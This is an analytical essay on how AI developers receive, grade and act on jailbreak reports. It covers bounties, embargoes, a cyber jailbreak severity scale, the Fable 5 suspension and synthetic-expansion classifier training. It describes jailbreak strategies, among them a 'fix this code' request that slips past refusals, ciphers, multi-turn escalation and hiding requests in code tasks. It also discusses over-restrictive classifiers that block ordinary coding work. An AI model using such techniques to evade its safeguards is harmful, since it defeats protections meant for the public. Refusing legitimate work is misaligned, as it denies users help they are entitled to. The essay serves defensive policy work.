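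The pay is also low for most of those who try. Anthropic's $55,000 works out to about $15 per hour spent by the 339 successful entrants, and 335 of them got nothing. Many probably joined for the challenge or the credit. A secrecy agreement takes away much of the credit, so a company that insists on one should expect to pay more.

### Floods of worthless reports

A bounty open to anyone can also make worthless reports profitable. Suppose it pays $1,000 and tired reviewers wrongly accept one worthless report in 500. Each such report then earns its sender $2 on average. Few people would spend an afternoon writing one for $2, but a language model can write one for a few cents. If each takes an hour to reject, the company's experts spend about 500 hours on these reports for every $1,000 it wrongly pays out.

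Volunteers have less time than companies to review reports. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that many other programs rely on. In January 2026 he announced that curl would end its bounty for reporting flaws. Too many reports described flaws that did not exist, and language models had written many of them. He wanted to remove the financial incentive to send them. curl still accepts unpaid reports.

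AI companies can screen out invented jailbreaks more easily than curl's maintainers could screen out invented bugs. A maintainer has to read code to work out whether an alleged flaw is real, whereas a company can run a reported prompt automatically and discard the report if the model refuses. That test won't work when a reporter argues that an answer is more dangerous than it looks, because only a specialist can judge that. Limiting the program to invited reporters reduces the number of reports, but it excludes people nobody thought to invite.

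OpenAI's security bounty relies on bonuses instead. It multiplies the basic reward for high-quality reports that reliably demonstrate the flaw, and it pays regular contributors more through a five-tier loyalty scheme. The quality bonus seems sensible, but the loyalty scheme is riskier if staff come to treat a high tier as evidence that the next report is true. A patient manipulator can earn a high tier with honest reports and then use it to get a false one believed.

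### Open channels without pay

Unpaid channels attract people who report out of duty, for recognition, or because they want a particular change. In 2026 Anthropic opened an unpaid channel on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may submit without a secrecy agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. They think this openness resulted from pressure after the government's intervention, since Anthropic's biology programme remains closed.

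Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons inside its products, which give users no way to describe a method of attack. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply.

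Fear of lawsuits could explain some of this silence, because a company that acknowledges a danger creates a record that victims could later use in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this but have no direct evidence of it, and understaffing would produce the same silence.

Reporters face legal risk too. Probing a model for dangerous answers usually breaks the terms of use, so a researcher can lose an account, or worse, for finding a flaw. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel ask companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. This promise, called a safe harbour, costs a company almost nothing, and an academic who needs continued access to the model may value it more than a small bounty.

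### Secrecy terms and embargoes

The biology bounties require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Under Anthropic's terms, participants need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that neither agreement has an end date and that both leave it unclear whether a tester may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Attacks often transfer between models, so an NDA meant to keep a jailbreak from criminals may also prevent other companies from learning about it and blocking it.

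The companies have reason to be cautious, because anyone can use a published jailbreak for biological weapons until every affected developer has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and propose an embargo, as is usual in software security. The reporter would say nothing publicly for a limited period, often a few months, while the company fixes the flaw. Governments and other affected developers could hear about it during the embargo. Afterwards, the reporter could describe the work in general terms, but the exact prompts and dangerous answers would stay confidential.

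Anthropic already does something like this when its models find a serious flaw in another organisation's software, by setting a deadline after which it may publish. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the deadline will be 30 days in 2027 because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide* says the deadline was 90 days and that the policy doesn't cover flaws outsiders report to Anthropic. Testers in Anthropic's own bounty may have to keep their findings secret permanently.

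The two cases aren't quite alike. A retrained classifier may block the reported prompt but still miss a close variant, and even a general description of the method could help people find that variant. This justifies withholding the method for longer, but hardly justifies hiding that a serious flaw existed, when it was reported, or how long the company took to respond.

Embargoes give reporters some leverage. A competitor, or an activist group with a strong view on what models should refuse, could threaten to publish the flaw on day 30 unless the company blocks a whole subject. As the deadline approaches, the quickest fix is to lower the classifier's threshold or widen its safety margin, which blocks more legitimate requests from ordinary users. An embargo agreement should therefore set only the date when the reporter may go public, and leave the choice of fix to the company. A neutral party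 should decide on requests for more time.

### Companies that grade their own failures

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain that the rubrics are not public. A company that grades its own failures benefits from a low grade, which saves money and lets it keep advertising that its safeguards held, while the tester benefits from a high one. Without a published standard, testers learn to exaggerate because they expect the company to mark their findings down.

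They want companies to publish their rubrics in enough detail for a specialist to apply them, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the overrides would appear in published statistics. However, a dishonest reporter can use a public rubric to see which claims score highest. This matters little for a jailbreak, since the company can check what the model produces. The danger is greater when the score depends on the reporter's own account, for example of how often people misuse an answer. In those cases, the company should ask for evidence before it awards points. Anthropic and several partners have published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, so a public rubric is feasible.

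Reporters also find it hard to learn whether a company has fixed a flaw after accepting their report. In December 2026 a researcher complained that exactly the same prompts for a jailbreak called Inception still worked on Claude after Anthropic had marked his report as resolved. This is one man's account of one attack, summarized from his article by the Greek news site iGuRu.gr in *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic could easily settle such complaints by rerunning the attacks from old reports against each new classifier and telling the reporters the results.

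### Sending one report to every company

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to replace the many incompatible reporting forms they had surveyed. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system refuses the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime. Otherwise, the reporter fills in between six and about 30 fields. The system produces a machine-readable file and suggests developers, security agencies and incident databases that could receive it. The reporter chooses where to send it, and FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

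*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a system for reporting AI flaws. Without it, according to the paper, reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. In July 2026 the system was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tried it on real flaws and helped remove confusing questions, but nobody had yet measured whether it brought in more reports or got flaws fixed sooner.

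It would also make false reports easier to spread. One submission could reach every large developer in an afternoon, and a company may treat a rival's decision to block something as confirmation when both are acting on the same report. If several companies retrain on a false report, users will encounter the same new false positive at each of them. Keeping no central copy protects reporters and leaves nothing to steal, but it also means companies have no shared record of who has sent bad reports before. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the routing without proper access controls. A permanent number on each report would at least let companies see when ten warnings came from the same report, though each company should still check that report separately.

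A written form with the prompts attached would have helped in June 2026, because Anthropic needed something it could run, however credible the source was. Anthropic said it had only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's removal, while the US administration relied on a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS.

### An independent clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and set up an organisation to mediate between reporters and companies. It would check reporters' identities, accept jailbreaks all year, have specialists grade them against a common rubric, and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. It would also manage the embargo, pay reporters from a fund that the companies finance, and publish how many flaws each model had and how long repairs took. Longpre and Appel proposed a similar centre in 2025.

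The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has been a clearing house of this kind for software since 1988, and it has begun to handle jailbreaks. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) warned that two techniques, one of them also called Inception, worked on several companies' models. If this is the attack in the December complaint, it still worked on Claude more than a year and a half after that public warning. A clearing house can tell companies about a flaw but can't make them fix it, so publishing repair times may be its strongest power.

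A clearing house would appeal to a company worried about manipulation mainly because it would see reports to every developer. It could notice a tester selling one finding five times under different names, or a trade association complaining to each company about the same product. It would also have less reason than a company to understate a flaw, because it would neither pay with its own money nor be embarrassed by the flaw. It would be less independent if two or three large developers supplied most of the fund.

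Concentrating reports creates risks, the most obvious being theft. A clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for many models, and one corrupt employee could sell them all. Even an honest intermediary may come to value the size of its collection. During the Fable 5 shutdown, 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, advertised on its blog that it already had 11 jailbreaks of its own. Each of those is a useful warning if the developer has the details, but the total is good publicity for 0DIN even if the developer doesn't have them.

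Identity checks and accreditation would repeat the problem with Europe's trusted flaggers, because organisations with staff to spare for paperwork would qualify first. A common rubric would also spread one grader's misjudgement to every developer, whereas today a second company might notice the mistake.

CNAS wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and decide what to publish. These agencies have expertise and secure facilities that a charity would struggle to match. But they belong to the government that forced Fable 5 offline, which raises the same objection as a trusted flagger with the power to issue orders. A separate body that could call on their specialists would face less government pressure.

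Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that the clearing house could host shared datasets for training classifiers. This is the riskiest part of the plan, because one set of crafted examples could enter every developer's classifier. The clearing house could more safely circulate the reported prompt, the model's answer and the specialists' reasons for their grade, and let each company write its own training examples. The extra cost would be hardest for small developers to afford, but a mistake in one company's examples would affect only that company's classifier.

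## Checking a report and grading its severity

Before a company retrains a classifier on a report, it has to find out whether the report is true and how much the reported behaviour matters. A clearing house would face the same job. The work has a natural order:

1. Reproduce the behaviour.
2. Give the same task to weaker models that anyone can use.
3. Estimate how widely the method works.
4. Record the reporter's interests.
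5. Grade the severity, and only then choose a response.

The grade has to come before the response because people who have already decided to block a technique will tend to find it serious.

### Reproducing the behaviour

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one failed attempt to reproduce a jailbreak is weak evidence that the report is false. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, a company that tries it five times has a 59% chance of failing every time (0.9 to the fifth power) and may reject a true report. Thirty tries reduce that chance to about 4%. The company also has to test the same version of the model that the reporter used, with the same classifier in front of it.

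An answer to a harmful question doesn't prove that a jailbreak succeeded, because the answer may be wrong or useless. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls judging jailbreak success an unresolved problem and finds that existing methods often misread the model's answer. Its method splits the harmful question into weighted sub-questions, scores the answer to each and combines the scores. For a request about a poison, the sub-questions might cover the ingredients, the quantities and the order of the steps. If the quantities carry most of the weight, an answer that only lists textbook ingredients scores low. The combined score can still mislead when every step is essential, because an answer that lacks one step may score well but be useless.

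The company and the reporter may also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. The week Fable 5 came out, an independent researcher claimed to have broken it. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, and had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. The distinction is fair, but it would be more credible if someone other than the company had made it.

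When Claude finds flaws in other people's software, external security firms review the findings for Anthropic and notify the software's maintainers. The firms count a finding as a true positive if the flaw is real, even if nobody intends to fix it. Reports about classifiers also need separate judgments of whether a jailbreak is real and whether it justifies a change.

### Comparing the result with weaker models

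In a baseline test, the company gives the reported task to weaker models and ordinary tools that the public can already use. If they do it equally well, blocking it on the stronger model does little to hinder an attacker. This test would help with the pesticide association's 40 files. The 15 health questions would all reproduce, but an answer about whether spray can cause headaches tells a poisoner nothing that isn't already on a public health website.

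The company can get almost any result it wants from a carelessly designed baseline test. Hints, extra tries and tasks easy enough for every model to solve all make the weaker models look equal to the stronger one. The company should therefore publish the models, prompts and number of tries, and include some tasks that the weaker models fail.

### Measuring breadth and recording interests

Reporters tend to send their successes, so the company has to choose the tasks itself when it estimates how widely a method works. It might draw 50 tasks from across the classifier's subject and count how many the method unlocks. A jailbreak that unlocks 40 is close to universal, while one that unlocks two calls for a narrow repair at most. Anthropic also recognises a middle case, the narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks only one dangerous behaviour. It usually rates these as low to moderate because their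 narrowness limits what an attacker can do.

The file should also record who employs the reporter, what the reporter stands to gain or lose from a change to the classifier, who asked for the test, and whom else the reporter has told. This information helps a reviewer guess what the reporter left out, such as tasks where the method failed, but it doesn't show whether the report is true. The company should keep the same record for any outside expert it consults, and for itself.

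### The draft severity scale

Software security has had a common grading system for about two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The AI industry had no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks when Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic outlined one on 30 June 2026 and published a fuller draft within days. Its partners on the scale include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), covers only cyberattacks, and a grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

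| Axis | Question for the grader | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks and types of attack does it work? | One vulnerability | Many different targets and types |
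| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill turn the method into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the method? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is about skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using language models. A jailbreak can therefore be easy for any beginner to run but produce only what a beginner could look up. Capability gain is also lower if only some of a method's many outputs work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick them out.

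The grader adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), for example, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, while a tutorial example of SQL injection, an old way of slipping commands into a website's database, gets CJS-0.

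If the capability gain is zero, the grader records CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the method is. Otherwise, graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because one particular output, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, is dangerous enough to need a response. Other reasons are that the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or that attackers could combine it with other open findings.

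Anthropic illustrates the stop at zero with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that many Java programs use. Researchers discovered it in December 2021, and it got the maximum CVSS score of 10 (Beraud, 2024). Anthropic imagines that somebody jailbreaks a model into finding this flaw. Two of its three examples are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw then, so the jailbreak counts as more severe. The third is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain and the severity level are both zero, even though the model does the same thing in all three examples.

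That is sensible for a flaw that defenders have known about for years. It is less comfortable for a general skill, such as finding flaws nobody knows about. Once several public models have that skill, a jailbreak that releases it scores zero even though attackers are better armed than before. (Blocking it on one more model would admittedly not disarm them.)

Under the draft, a company can't lower a finding's grade after adding up the scores. This partly answers a complaint from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who say that AI companies contest the severity of testers' findings and set the timetable for repairs on their own. But the company still assigns the scores, and a single zero for capability gain produces the lowest grade. A powerful reporter may persuade the company to raise a grade, while a programmer who thinks the grade is too high can't get it lowered. Reporters can also raise the discoverability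 score themselves by publishing.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns against repeating a mistake made with software flaws. For years, the US government set its agencies' repair deadlines using CVSS scores, which ignored whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or could even reach the affected machine. It now uses a method that considers such circumstances. The CJS scale similarly leaves out where a model is deployed, although a jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

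Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades. It would prefer to build on a scoring project at OWASP, a software security group, and its author acknowledges being a founding member of that project. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed its own rating system in November 2026, based on capability gain, scope and ease of use. This may give the industry a common standard, but it would still belong to the developers.

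No axis measures how much a fix would harm ordinary users, which is a larger omission for anyone who retrains classifiers. The draft also specifies little about how to respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures at once for the worst ones, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, but a CJS-0 finding could lead to no action or to a new classifier.

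### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. On Thursday evening, Amazon called US administration officials about a report on how its researchers had got past those safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called officials that evening or the next morning. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to the White House by phone.

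Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat but no details. At 5.21 p.m. the government issued an export control order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everybody, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

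The two sides disagree about what happened that Friday. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" about the release. The source told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

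Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the opposite view. The company complained that the government's evidence was only verbal, called the jailbreak narrow, and argued that recalling models on such grounds would essentially stop every developer from releasing new ones.

Anthropic was better informed than its complaint about verbal evidence suggests. By the time it published the statement, it had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and it had apparently sent a copy to an outside expert before the order arrived. So it had enough to start testing, but it lacked confirmation that this report was the government's only concern. It may not have been, because Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor did not know what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic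 said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If the source is right, the government acted on feedback it had requested. Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it had first told Anthropic.

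### What Amazon's researchers found

The fullest description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who set up the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and now runs Luta Security, which advises on handling vulnerability reports. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. According to her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

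A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the repairs to locate the flaws. Moussouris argues that nobody can remove this ability from a model without making it worse at the work of defenders, who find, fix and test all day. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that the government's order was misguided.

More worryingly, Anthropic reports that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may be one of the test scripts Moussouris mentions, since the obvious way to check a repair is to try the attack again.

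Anthropic ran a baseline test on the findings and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same flaws. It also lists eight other models that produced the same demonstration of the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results are strong evidence that Amazon had not extracted anything special, but weaker evidence about what somebody else could extract with the same words. Amazon used known or planted flaws, and Anthropic described the ones it had seen as relatively simple, so equal scores on them can't show that the models are equally dangerous. A better test would be to have Fable 5 "fix" code containing a difficult flaw that the weaker models miss. If it succeeded, those three words would give access to some of the skill that makes Mythos dangerous. (Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on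 which the UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability.) Anthropic says the technique exposed no such skill, but its account includes no test of this kind.

Moussouris also has interests that should be recorded. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, although the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes her as saying that it was not paying her. She also spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work from an earlier set of export controls, so her opposition to this order was predictable. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order, but she says her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore better evidence of how much defenders value such models than of what Amazon found.

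### Grading Amazon's report

Anthropic reported that weaker public models found the same flaws and produced the same exploit. If so, the technique scores zero for capability gain, which ends the grading at CJS-0. This grade is an inference from the published draft and from tests by Anthropic, whose own model was offline, so it is only as reliable as those tests.

The whole grade depends on the zero for capability gain, because the technique would score well above zero on at least two of the other axes. Discoverability would be at or near the maximum, since anyone might type "fix this code" by accident. Breadth would be above zero, since the technique worked on more than one flaw. Ease of weaponization is harder to judge, because the prompt is trivial but the scripts took manual work. If a test on difficult flaws had shown even a slight capability gain, all of these scores would have counted.

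An official who wanted a higher grade could also quote Moussouris. One reason for raising a level is that the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that the developer will take a long time to patch. This is close to how she describes "fix this code", though she meant it as a reason to leave the model alone. The draft doesn't make clear whether a grader may raise a finding that has already stopped at zero.

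Anthropic also wrote the scale after the suspension, and the scale assigns its lowest grade to the kind of finding that had just lost the company more than two weeks of business. Amazon helped draft it, but that is only a modest safeguard because Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Still, Anthropic did not invent the principle for the scale. It had argued on the day of the order that other public models could find the same flaws, and the open letter independently made the same argument.

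### Severity or standing

If CJS-0 is the right grade, the severity hardly justifies the classifier that Anthropic trained in response, which blocks the technique over 99% of the time but causes more false positives in ordinary coding. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive. The security benefit is also doubtful, because Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's own baseline test. Someone who repeated Amazon's experiment would therefore still get an answer from a model that could find the flaws.

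The classifier also fits poorly with Anthropic's published list of safeguards, which includes fixing simple vulnerabilities among the benign uses that Anthropic does not intend to block. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which weakens the argument that the classifier is a precaution in case the technique also works on difficult flaws. More likely, Anthropic trained the classifier because it needed the government to lift the order. It did so "working closely with the government", and the order ended soon afterwards.

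The government's own response is harder to assess. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos. On that view, what mattered was the capability behind the safeguards, and even a small hole might justify action before anybody knew its size. Possible use by a Chinese-linked group would strengthen the case. Against this, researchers from the government's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. (Resilient Cyber credits the centre with verifying the 99% figure, which goes further than Anthropic's own account.)

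Amazon's standing helped its report reach the people who could act on it. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that Jassy met with White House officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, shortly after the researchers broke the safeguards, and that President Trump soon signed off on the restrictions. Sacks defended the order by citing the source's credibility. Amazon's report led to a new classifier in less than three weeks, while even an established tester such as Gleave gets no promise of action.

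Kahn recounts that a source told Axios that officials regarded Moussouris, Anthropic's reviewer, as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have inflamed the dispute. If the source is right, some officials judged a technical review partly by its author's politics. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes.

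A later comparison makes the treatment of Fable 5 look more unusual. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the government had not considered a comparable threat, could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. FAR.AI published these results in late July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so they don't show how well the original safeguards would have worked.

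On the public evidence, Amazon's standing explains the speed of the response, and probably the new classifier, better than severity does. Secret evidence of an attack could change that judgement about the government's order, but it would do less to explain the classifier, given where the blocked requests go. This doesn't imply that Amazon acted in bad faith. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown, although as a rival developer it might also have gained. We can't weigh the interests of the other five companies without knowing who they are.

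### What a fixed procedure would have changed

Under a fixed procedure, Amazon would have sent the same written report, with prompts, code and outputs, to Anthropic and the government's testers at the same time. Everyone would then know when Anthropic had heard about the technique and whether it had refused to repair a flaw it understood. The procedure would also have required a record of the calls from the other companies, including the callers' names and interests.

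The government's testers could have run the baseline test themselves. Anthropic said on the evening of the order that other public models found the same flaws, so a first comparison evidently takes hours or days. Officials had little reason to take the company's word for it and would have had more reason to believe their own staff, especially if those staff had also tried the technique on difficult flaws. Both sides could also have agreed on a list of outside reviewers before any dispute, which would have made it harder to dismiss one of them for her politics.

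Somebody could also have checked whether anyone had used the technique. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The model had been public for only three days when the order came, so the records should have covered the whole period since its release. "Fix this code" is too common a request to identify an attacker by itself, but the government could have supplied the accounts or methods it suspected. Anthropic mentions no such search in its account of the episode.

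During these tests, Anthropic could have had Opus 4.8 handle requests to repair vulnerable code for a week, with a published end date. That would have partly met the government's demand for a fix or a pause, and programmers could still have used Fable 5 for everything else. A CJS-0 result would have ended the restriction, while a higher grade would have justified a new classifier, with the tests providing evidence of what it needed to block.

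Anthropic's procedures could not have bound the government, which had the legal power to act and may have had intelligence it would not share. Officials worried about Mythos itself might have issued the order regardless of the severity grade. But they would have had to explain why they were overriding their own testers' results, and Anthropic would have had less reason to keep a broad restriction once the order ended.

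Anthropic has since promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, and submit new safeguards for independent testing. These promises should make the next dispute less chaotic, but they don't help a programmer whose harmless request the resulting classifier blocks. After the relaunch, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that keep defenders from finding bugs. The looser rules in Fable 5.1 are roughly what a CJS-0 grade would have pointed to in June.

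## Turning a confirmed report into training data

A severity grade helps a company decide how quickly to act on a confirmed report, but not what to change. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists four things the company weighs when it responds to a jailbreak: how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, how much work a fix would take, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. The severity scale Anthropic drafted a year later has no axis for the effect on users, so the company has to consider that effect when it decides what to change.

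### Choosing what to change

Sometimes the classifier isn't at fault, and new training data won't fix the problem. During Anthropic's first bounty, one tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, a software error had let testers receive up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) after the classifier flagged an answer.

If one customer keeps attacking the classifier and the attacks fail, the company only needs to suspend that customer's account, which affects nobody else. Suspension isn't enough if the attacks succeed and other people could copy them.

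Lowering the threshold is the fastest change to the classifier itself, because it needs no training. If the reported exchange scored just below the threshold, a small reduction will catch it, but if the classifier scored it as plainly harmless, the company would have to lower the threshold so far that it blocked many other exchanges. Even a small reduction affects every other subject, so a lower threshold suits an emergency, with a fixed date for raising it again.

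Rewriting a rule in the constitution makes sense when the rules omit or mishandle a kind of request, because the classifier may then be doing what the company trained it to do. If the rule is clear but the classifier misses a request that breaks it, usually because an attacker has disguised the request, it makes sense to add training examples.

Neither change helps when a harmless request and a harmful one look the same. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher may ask exactly what an attacker would ask. The company then has to consider who is asking. Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers after manually checking that their organisations are legitimate and keep their systems secure.

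### Who decides what counts as harmful

A training example consists of a text and a label, harmful or harmless. A reporter can supply the text, but the company should label it, because a reporter naturally judges an exchange by what it would mean in the reporter's own business.

A recent case comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company that sells a safety classifier to other businesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a customer such as a bank may notice that the classifier is letting through requests for help with gambling. If the bank doesn't want its chatbot to discuss gambling at all, it can instruct the chatbot not to. But the classifier also screens other customers' traffic, which may include messages from people trying to stop gambling. Sangfor's security staff therefore decide where to draw the line between harmful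 and harmless requests. They count a request as harmful if it seeks help with betting or cheating, or encourages gambling. Requests that discuss gambling as a social problem, analyse it for regulators or discourage it count as harmless, even if they use the same words.

Synthetic expansion makes the label more important, because it can turn one wrong label into 1,000.

Labels assigned by the company aren't neutral either. Sangfor sorts harmful requests into ten categories that follow the content rules of the country where it operates, and one category covers damage to the nation's reputation. It has also trained its classifier to catch false claims about which country a territory belongs to. The classifier's score on such claims rose from 22 to 99 on a 100-point scale that counts both missed cases and false alarms. The same method can teach a classifier a political line as efficiently as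 a safety rule, so outsiders need to be able to read the company's written rules for what counts as harmful.

### How synthetic expansion works

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced synthetic expansion as a defence against jailbreaks. They doubted that anyone could build a classifier that would stop every new jailbreak, and proposed instead that companies learn to block a whole family of attacks after seeing a few examples.

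They tested the idea on six attack strategies. One writes the harmful request in a cipher. Another starts with innocent questions and works up to the harmful one over several turns. A third asks the model to add a warning to dangerous answers instead of refusing. The others hide the request inside a task such as completing a computer program, fill the prompt with examples of a model complying, or use a second model to keep rewording the request until it works. The procedure had five steps:

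1. Take one successful attack for each strategy.
2. Give it to a language model along with a different harmful goal, and ask the model to summarise the strategy and write a new attack that uses it. Repeat this 1,000 times per strategy.
3. Mix the resulting 5,000 to 6,000 attacks with an equal number of ordinary prompts from WildChat.
4. Train an existing classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, further on this mixture.
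5. Reset the threshold so that the system refuses as many requests as it did before.

Without the last step, the classifier could have stopped more attacks simply by refusing more of everything.

The success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell more than 240-fold, averaged over three chatbots. To imitate attackers who adapt, the researchers also altered each strategy, for example by replacing a simple letter-shifting cipher with Morse code. The success rate of these altered attacks fell more than 15-fold. The generated variants accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the observed attacks, about 12% of all familiar and altered attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the variants.

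The language model didn't always do what Peng and colleagues asked. In one case it was supposed to request instructions for a bomb made from household items, but it requested instructions for a device to warn neighbours of an emergency. The researchers say there were many such failures and describe no step for removing them, so harmless requests could have entered the training data labelled as harmful.

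The evidence on harmless requests is also weaker than the evidence on attacks. The researchers measured refusals on WildChat, which had also supplied the harmless training prompts, and they acknowledge that this probably explains part of the good result. Ordinary chatbot conversations include few requests that resemble attacks, so the test is weak evidence of how the classifier would treat requests from a toxicologist or a crime novelist.

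### How companies use it

Anthropic tried synthetic expansion on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its earlier classifiers. It split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half, trained a classifier on those variants and tested it on the later half. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one or two hours, though releasing it could take days. This was a fairly easy test, because both halves came from the same exercise and the later attackers probably reused many of the earlier tricks.

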